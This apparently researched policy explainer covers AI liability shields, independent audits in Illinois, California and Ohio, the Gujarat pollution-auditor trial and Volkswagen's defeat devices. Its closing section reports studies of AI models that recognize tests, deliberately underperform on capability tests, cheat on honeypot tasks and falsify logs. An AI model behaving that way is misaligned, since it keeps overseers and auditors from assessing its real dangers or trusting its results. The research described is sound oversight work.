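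Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's formal name, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on what it finds. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer may forbid copying and make the auditor work on its premises. The signed report has to cover:

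- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor managed them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

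The auditor checks compliance with a section of the law that also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An audit should therefore cover whether the developer's safety claims are true, as well as whether it published them. It need not judge whether the developer's tests were strong enough to find a danger. For example, a developer that tried its model ten times on an office network could pass if it disclosed that this was all it did.

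The warehouses could still sue that developer, because SB 315 leaves other legal remedies in place. The developer that hid the refrigeration result would be worse off than under SB 3444. An auditor might find the missing result, and an employee who worked on catastrophic risks could report it to the state with protection from retaliation. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties are tiny compared with a $2 billion loss, so most of the financial pressure on a developer would still come from the possibility of damages.

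### The dispute over a federal waiver

The liability shield became a national issue in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the labs wanted a liability exemption and that Congress should not consider one. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build.

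Bessent described a broader request than the one in Amodei's plan. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Amodei had proposed a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Permission to hold such conversations is very different from immunity when a model kills people. Bracken also gives the example of OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill.

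Bessent repeated the refusal on CNBC. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, quotes him objecting that labs could not both warn of a 10% chance of extinction and ask the government to take over their liability. Extinction is a poor example for his case, since nobody would be left to sue. His argument is much stronger for a disaster the developer would survive and could afford to pay for, such as the $2 billion loss of vaccines. SB 3444 would have removed liability for that kind of disaster.

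## California SB 813: certification as a defense

California's SB 813 required a certificate from an outside verifier, whereas Illinois's SB 3444, proposed a year later, would have rewarded developers for publishing reports they wrote themselves. SB 813's sponsor was Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit that hoped to become one of the verifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a collection of the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses, shows that the bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Senator Jerry McNerney replaced that text with the AI proposal in March.

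### The original design

To become a verifier, an organization would first have had to send a plan to California's attorney general. The plan would have had to explain how the organization would audit models and deal with severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, how developers would disclose the risks they found, and which updates to a model would require a new certificate. The attorney general would have assessed the plan, the staff's qualifications and the organization's independence from the AI industry, and could then have designated the organization as a verifier for three years.

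Certification would be voluntary. A verifier would certify developers that took "heightened care" and followed best practices, and would have to withdraw the certificate from any model that stopped meeting the requirements.

The certificate mattered most in court, where it gave the defendant an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage if the model was certified when the harm happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so, unlike under SB 3444, even a reckless developer could have used the defense.

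In the vaccine case, the developer would have to prove that its certificate was valid on the night the refrigeration failed. If the developer proved this, the warehouse would lose, even if it could show that the verifier had never tested the model on industrial controls.

The defense also covered companies that merely used a certified model. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose analysis appears on the CalMatters page, gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The staff added that such a company would have a reason not to examine the system, since it could not intend a harm it didn't know about.

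### Ball's case for private regulators

Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, sets out a fuller version of the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorize as many private regulators as it saw fit, and each could try its own standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could choose one of these regulators or none. A developer that joined one and met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from tort claims over its users' misuse of its models.

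Ball's safe harbor is narrower than the protection in SB 813. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people, because no user would have misused it. It is less clear whether his safe harbor would cover the vaccine accident. The wholesaler asked the model to get its goods to the front of the queue, and the model broke in without being told to, so the warehouse could argue that there was no misuse. If the wholesaler had told the model to ruin a rival's stock, the safe harbor would clearly apply. SB 813 would have protected the developer in both cases.

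Ball defends the safe harbor by comparing AI to other technologies that the whole economy depends on. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not because a customer used electricity to commit a crime. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Ball argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that courts would struggle to decide which ones its developer should have foreseen.

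A developer has much more control over what its model will do than a phone company has over what its customers say, which weakens the comparison. Ball's own list of safeguards includes watching for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and he says only the developer can take primary responsibility for these tasks. He answers that regulation should make developers do them, as it does for phone and power companies. The case for the safe harbor therefore depends heavily on how good the private regulators are.

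Ball doubts that a single government agency would do better. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress might not fund one properly. Professions that AI threatens could also lobby the agency for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed person review a model's work. Ball also argues that developers may share sensitive safety information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

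Ball and SB 813 also differed on what to certify. He would regulate the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, because developers now update models almost weekly and a certificate for one model could soon be out of date. SB 813 was at first unclear about what verifiers would certify, but an amendment specified individual models and applications.

### Competition and lenient verifiers

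Supporters of private verification expect competition to raise standards. Fathom told legislators that a certificate would give careful companies a market advantage, creating a "race to the top". Verifiers could also update their tests as models changed, without waiting for a new statute. A verifier that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous hacking skills would attract clients, and others would copy its method. Ball argues more broadly that people distrust monopolies in most industries but assume that regulation has to be a monopoly.

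Under SB 813, developers would have paid the verifiers, so verifiers would have competed to offer what developers wanted. A developer might want a demanding certificate if buyers of AI systems could tell it from an easy one, but either certificate would have given the developer the same defense in court. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned that competition for business could lead verifiers to lower their standards in a "race to the bottom".

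The invented figures for the vaccine accident show how strong this temptation could be. Suppose two verifiers charge the same fee. The strict one makes the developer spend $1 million on care, which cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 4%. The lenient one requires nothing. If the developer has to pay for any accident, it does better with the strict verifier, because the care costs less than the expected damages it prevents. If either certificate removes all liability, choosing the lenient verifier saves the developer $1 million but exposes the public to an extra $3.6 million in expected harm.

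Ball acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom. His main protection against it is that private regulators need the government's authorization and work under its oversight, which gives the government a way to stop one that sells easy certificates. SB 813 spelled out how this might work. The attorney general could revoke a verifier's designation if:

- its plan was materially misleading
- it systematically failed to follow the plan
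- it lost its independence from the industry
- new technology made its methods obsolete
- a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The last ground makes the verifier accountable for outcomes, although the developer's defense depends only on compliance. A verifier that certified a dangerous model could lose its whole business after one accident.

The other safeguards were weak. Verifiers would audit their own independence, and the attorney general could not modify their plans. The bill set out no procedure for monitoring verifiers beyond their own reports, and the only penalty for misconduct was losing the designation. Even then, the developer would keep its defense for harm that happened while its certificate was valid. Fathom thought that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify, so an attorney general might hesitate to revoke a designation.

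Verifiers would face the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, whom the factories they inspected chose and paid.

### How the liability protection disappeared

The Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 by 10 votes to 0 on April 29, 2025, but only after McNerney agreed to weaken the defense. The new version, dated May 1, gave developers a rebuttable presumption that they had exercised reasonable care, but did not protect companies that merely used a model. It also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, stopping it for the year.

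In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (October 2025), Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a refined SB 813 would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection, and that he expected similar bills in two other states. Under the revised model, a company could seek certification for a particular area of risk, such as children's safety, and receive protection from "certain levels of legal risk".

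When the California bill returned in January 2026, it contained no legal protection for developers. A new state commission would designate the verifiers, now called independent verification organizations. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". This was a reasonable objection, since the defense had been the main reason for a developer to join. The Senate still passed the bill, by 31 votes to 7.

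The Assembly rewrote SB 813 several times that summer. In June it assigned the commission to write two levels of safety standards, one for minimum compliance and a stricter one for verifiers to apply. In August legislators removed the commission and both levels, and gave the remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

The bill's definition of independence also changed. The August 24 version barred verifiers from depending financially on the companies they assessed. Two days later, a new version allowed verifiers to accept payment from those companies at market rates, if the payment did not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying extra to pass, but a developer that fails can still switch to another verifier.

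The final bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. According to the text on CalMatters, the agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how verifiers qualify and how they can lose their status. The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a recognized standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the ordinary rule in negligence cases. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had argued in 2025 that courts could already give a good certificate due weight and ignore a bad one.

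The law may still put some pressure on developers to have their models checked. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the bill, feared that voluntary audits would become expected because a jury might ask why a developer had skipped one. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that somebody with technical expertise should "check the homework" of AI developers. A developer that hires a lenient verifier now gains much less than it would have under the 2025 bill, because a plaintiff's lawyers can attack the quality of the audit.

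### Ohio's stronger presumption

Ohio legislators proposed a version that kept the legal protection. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license verifiers for specific risks, much as in Fathom's revised model. Each verifier would have to define an acceptable level of risk reduction and choose measurable results that show whether models achieve it. A developer or user of a verified model would get a presumption against liability, but only for injuries from a risk the verifier had checked, so a certificate for children's safety would not provide that presumption in the vaccine warehouse case.

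This protection is stronger than the word "presumption" suggests. To overcome it, an injured person needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which is that a claim is more likely true than not. The evidence must show that the defendant did something on a list of forbidden acts and that this was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the injury. The list includes reckless or intentional misconduct, misleading the verifier, breaking promises made to it, and failing to carry out the corrections it ordered, but not ordinary carelessness.

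Under the list, a developer fares much worse for hiding a result than for running a weak test. If the developer had seen its model shut down refrigeration in 3 of 200 attempts and hidden this from the verifier, the warehouse could try to rebut the presumption on that ground. The warehouse would still have to discover the omission and show that it led to the loss, perhaps because the verifier would have refused the certificate. A developer that never tested industrial controls would probably keep its protection unless the verifier had required the test.

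Developers would also have to tell the verifier about risks identified after certification, or they could lose the presumption. This would give them more reason to report honestly, but as with the RISE Act, the duty starts only once the developer knows about the problem.

Ohio's bill is stricter with verifiers than California's was. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it verified caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. But a verifier could change its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change, so a verifier could use weaker tests for months before they were rejected.

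### What the injured person must prove

Each form of protection would change the vaccine case differently. In the table, the warehouse sues for negligence, the model had a valid certificate covering the risk, and the cap is $20 million, an invented figure.

| Rule | What the warehouse must prove about the developer's conduct | Most it can recover for its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | It was careless | $60 million |
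| Full defense (California, March 2025) | It intended the harm | $60 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care (California, May 2025) | It was careless, with evidence that contradicts the presumption | $60 million |
| Presumption against liability (Ohio) | It committed a listed act, by clear and convincing evidence | $60 million |
| Cap on damages | It was careless | $20 million |

In every row the warehouse must also show that the developer's conduct caused the loss.

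California's presumption would have changed little legally. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and under the May 2025 text, admissible evidence that contradicted the presumption was enough to overcome it. The warehouse could have used the same expert witness to prove carelessness and to overcome the presumption. In practice, the certificate might still have impressed a jury or led the warehouse to accept a smaller settlement.

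A cap limits what a developer pays when it is at fault, without changing how fault is decided. How the cap affects the developer's choice of verifier depends on its size. In the earlier example, the strict verifier's requirements cost $1 million and reduce the chance of an accident by six percentage points. If the developer pays the full cap after every accident, the strict verifier is cheaper when the cap is above about $17 million. Below that, the lenient verifier is cheaper, including under a full defense, which is equivalent to a cap of zero.

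### The SAFETY Act as a precedent

The United States already offers some companies a similar bargain. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, sellers of security products feared ruinous lawsuits if their products failed to stop another attack. The Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002 (SAFETY Act) lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection, which comes at two levels.

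At the first level, called designation, the department decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The seller's liability for claims arising from an act of terrorism cannot exceed that amount, and courts cannot award punitive damages. Because the seller must carry insurance, money up to the cap should be available to victims, which a cap alone would not guarantee.

The second level, called certification, requires a further review of whether the product works as intended and is safe to use. A certified seller is presumed to have the government contractor defense, which protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave the department information. A seller therefore has a strong reason not to lie in its application but, as with Ohio's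 bill, less reason to look for defects that the reviewer has not asked about.

The Act is a safer bargain for the public than the 2025 version of SB 813. A government department does the reviewing, so sellers cannot choose a lenient verifier. The protection is also much narrower, applying only to events that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be acts of terrorism, while SB 813 would have covered everyday injuries from any certified AI system.

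The department has approved hundreds of products and services under the program, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security and FireEye's malware-detection software. This suggests that developers would seek certificates if the legal reward were large enough. But the approvals are little evidence that the reviews make products safer, because the events that would test them are so rare.

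No court appears to have ruled on how far the protection extends. The closest test followed the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman fired on a concert from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts. MGM had hired a security company for the concert that had a SAFETY Act certification, and in 2018 it sued more than 1,000 victims, asking courts to declare that the Act protected MGM too. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM agreed in 2019 to settle for up to $800 million, before any court had decided whether the Act applied.

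## The Gujarat experiment: auditors paid by the firms they audit

How much paid evaluators skew their reports in AI developers' favor is hard to measure, because nobody knows a model's true dangers well enough to check the reports against them. Pollution is easier to check, since a second inspector can take another reading at the same chimney. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of doing this at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, along with a randomized trial of a system meant to make the auditors more honest.

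### The ordinary audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state was not stopping factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The case led the Gujarat High Court to order yearly audits of heavily polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a standard report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

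The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

Hardly anyone trusted the reports. A board official told the HKS Case Program (2016), which writes teaching cases at Harvard, that officials suspected some auditors but "had no proof". Plant owners sued to end the scheme, complaining that the board never acted on the reports, but they lost in 2010.

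Audits were also suspiciously cheap. Plants paid about $480 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200. But taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant and having a laboratory analyze them cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

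In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat $900 from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. This was enough to cover the sampling at an average plant and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges that did not compete for this work then rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew their readings might be rechecked. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

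Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

### False readings and real emissions

The gap was widest for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke that damage lungs. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the rechecks found that 59% did.

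Auditors reported emissions between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of rechecks fell in that range. A reading there lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The plants' real emissions did not cluster in that range, so the pattern did not come from plants aiming to just meet the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which makes sense if an auditor was inventing a safe number to avoid the cost of measuring.

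| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, in rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings of all pollutants that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with rechecks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The trial's main result, in the last row, is that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The particulate figures show that some false reporting continued.

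Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when auditing a plant in the reformed system. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the difference, because it rules out the explanation that the reformed system attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

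The size of this effect is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which risked the most from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful audits led plants to pollute less only when a serious penalty was likely.

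### Which change mattered most

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. The sample was too small to test the changes separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some would have done little alone. Auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent their readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would weigh the risk of a failed recheck against the business that a lenient reputation brings in. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

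Weaker evidence suggests that two of the parts, the bonus for accuracy and the rechecks, each helped on its own. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a downward trend, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus. In the ordinary system, auditors reported more accurately after a college had rechecked one of their plants.

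The trial offers no comparable evidence on random assignment or payment from a pool. This makes it less useful for AI policy, because those are the two changes that writers on AI auditing recommend most directly.

In a companion study, the researchers also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's ordinary market. This gives some support to Fathom's hope that careful developers will pay for a demanding certificate, but such demand did not come close to making auditors honest across the market as a whole.

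### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. The board's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who inspects a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee.

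3ie reported in 2019 that officials were examining the audit reports but had not started sending anyone back to the plants to recheck the readings. Examining reports is a poor substitute for rechecks, because an invented reading just under the limit looks the same on paper as a real one. A former official said the board had adopted the feasible suggestions first and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, held the rechecks back.

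India's Comptroller and Auditor General, which audits the government, has since criticized the scheme. According to the Lokmat Times, it complained that the audit reports were not public and left out data on chimney emissions, and it said this defeated the scheme's purpose. Neither this criticism nor 3ie's brief measures whether auditors kept reporting truthfully after the trial.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but made no changes. The national government has gone further with its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which require random assignment but also list audits commissioned by the company itself among an auditor's tasks. Mongabay-India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not address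 the conflict of interest that payment can create. The agency in charge, the National Productivity Council, must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not mention repeat measurements. As of late May 2026, it had not opened applications for auditors.

Some of the same researchers later worked with Gujarat on a market for emissions permits in Surat. The market relied on instruments that send live readings from the chimneys, and J-PAL reports that participating plants cut their emissions by 20–30%. A regulator with such instruments depends much less on what auditors choose to report, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

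### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which proposes a system of outside audits for AI, favors having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. It also suggests an oversight board that could discipline auditors and make companies change them regularly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to auditors whom the developer did not select. Under Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

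Random assignment should work for AI in principle, because it can stop a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator or dropping one that found too much, without anyone having to know how dangerous the model really is. The main obstacle is that few organizations can test a frontier model for catastrophic risks, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, so it would make sense to assign them for more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for markets where getting to know a client is expensive, such as financial auditing.

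Having a public body appoint auditors also has drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that it could cause delays, and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public body would. An appointed auditor can still have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer other services.

Drawing auditors at random wouldn't help much either if most of the pool had a stake in the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It also suggests a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

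Paying auditors from a pool should also work for AI audits, but a flat fee would be risky. In Gujarat the researchers could estimate the cost of a proper audit from the price of sampling. An AI evaluation has no natural end, because evaluators can always try more attacks. Suppose the fee is $2 million, a thorough evaluation costs $1.8 million and a superficial one costs $200,000. The evaluator keeps $200,000 if it is thorough and $1.8 million if it is not. A pool that paid for staff time and computing as the evaluator used them would remove most of this temptation, though someone would have to check the bills.

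### Rechecking an AI evaluation

Some AI results are easier to recheck than pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second evaluator can run the same test with the same tools. Repeating the test would catch an evaluator that invented or omitted a result.

Chance still complicates the comparison. If the model in the vaccine example shuts down refrigeration in 1.5% of attempts, an evaluator that makes 200 attempts will see this three times on average. A second evaluator that makes only 50 attempts has a 47% chance of never seeing it, in which case the two reports would disagree even though both evaluators were honest. Duflo and colleagues could average over many plants and nine pollutants to find out which auditors were biased. An AI evaluator might produce only a few reports a year, so a regulator would find it much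 harder to tell bias from chance.

Repeating a badly chosen test also does not correct the choice. Gujarat's rules fixed which pollutants an auditor measured and how, so the trial did not deal with auditors who measured the wrong thing. Exactly repeating ten failed attacks on an office network would probably confirm the report but leave the warehouse's industrial controls untested. The second evaluator would need to be free to design its own tests. If it then broke into the controls, that would prove the first report had missed a danger, but not that the first evaluator was dishonest, because the second may have been more skilled. If the model detects that it is being tested in both evaluations, even two careful evaluators may miss the same problem.

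The analogy is weakest for the judgment that a catastrophic risk is low enough to accept. Two competent people can look at the same test results and disagree about how likely an attacker is to succeed, or how much risk the public should bear. No later measurement will settle the disagreement, and even a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whether the original estimate was reasonable. A second opinion is still useful, particularly if it exposes an assumption the first evaluator did not defend, but it does not give a true value to check the first against, as a pollution reading from a chimney does.

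This difference weakens pay for accuracy the most, because Gujarat's bonus required a true value to compare with. An evaluator who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second expert would have a reason to guess what that expert will say. A bonus for each danger found would encourage exaggeration, unless it covered only dangers that someone else could reproduce.

Another way to pay for accuracy is to create cases with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this by giving evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and paying a bonus to those that find it. This would reward skill and effort without needing a true value for every real model. It would work only if evaluators could not tell the planted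 cases from real ones, and it would measure how well they find the kinds of danger the regulator thought to plant.

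## Volkswagen's diesel cars and AI models that recognize tests

The remedies tried in Gujarat deal with auditors who misreport their measurements. They do not help when a product behaves better during tests than at other times. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this in the United States for about seven years, and honest laboratories kept passing them.

### How the cars passed

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new car model. In the main emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, which every manufacturer knows in advance.

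Volkswagen's software used this predictability to recognize the test. A car tested on rollers speeds up and slows down on a set schedule while nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

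Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

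The evidence came from outside the certification system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California in 2013 with portable emissions instruments. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit on rollers at the state's own laboratory, and retesting them at a second laboratory would have produced the same misleading result.

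The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that the updated cars still polluted too much on the road. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference, and in September 2015 it admitted what the software did. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that the board and the EPA were opening investigations.

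### What Volkswagen paid

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice. It also agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties for cheating regulators and covering it up. Prosecutors did not have to show that the exhaust had made anyone ill, so these penalties are an example of accountability based on compliance rather than harm.

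A larger settlement in 2016, worth up to $14.7 billion, dealt mostly with the consequences of the cheating. About $10 billion was for buying back or repairing cars and compensating the people who had bought or leased them. Another $2.7 billion went into a trust for reducing nitrogen oxide pollution, for example by replacing old diesel buses. Volkswagen also had to invest $2 billion in charging stations and other support for electric cars.

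The compensation went to drivers whose cars were dirtier and worth less than Volkswagen had led them to believe. People who breathed the exhaust got nothing directly. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States, but nobody could identify the victims, so their families could hardly have sued. When harm is spread this thinly, penalties for cheating on the test can hold a company accountable even though victims can't sue for damages. The vaccine accident is different because the warehouse knows exactly what it lost.

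### How often AI models recognize a test

An AI model can also recognize a test, for example because the scenario is implausibly tidy or offers an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, so they miss cases in which the model recognizes the test but doesn't write that it has.

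OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that its model o3 mentioned alignment tests in its reasoning more often as one stage of training progressed. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of runs with such a mention rose from 2% early in the stage to 20.6% by the end. On tests of ability, it stayed at zero.

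OpenAI also looked for a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor it, whether or not it is in a test. In real use, reviewers confirmed this in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal company conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These rates come from different models and aren't directly comparable with o3's, but they are so much lower that the tests were probably easy to tell from ordinary work.

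Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. The card supports a rising trend, but the claim that models will always know is a guess.

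Counting written mentions of a test may also become less reliable. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. So if fewer runs mention a test, the model may be recognizing fewer tests or writing down less of its reasoning.

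### Whether recognition changes behavior

Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, in which an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. If that pattern held everywhere, tests would make models look less safe than they are in real use.

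The same study suggests that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than knowing that it is a test. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed them a lot. A false statement of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. As models get better at guessing, tests could start to make them look better than they are in real use.

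A little evidence suggests that this has begun. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line disclosed what the test measured. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, though it almost never cheated on most of the honeypots.

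A model looks safer when it scores low on tests of dangerous abilities. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions said that a model scoring too high on a set of questions would not be released. The finished o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% before the last part of its training. If a model did the same on a test of hacking skill, its developer could underestimate the danger even if nobody on its staff had been dishonest.

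In another test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, falsification dropped from 95.2% of runs to 0.7% after training, and metagaming dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing about oversight. An auditor who certified the model based on the 0.7% rate would be treating both possibilities as equally safe.

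### Flattery that nobody intended

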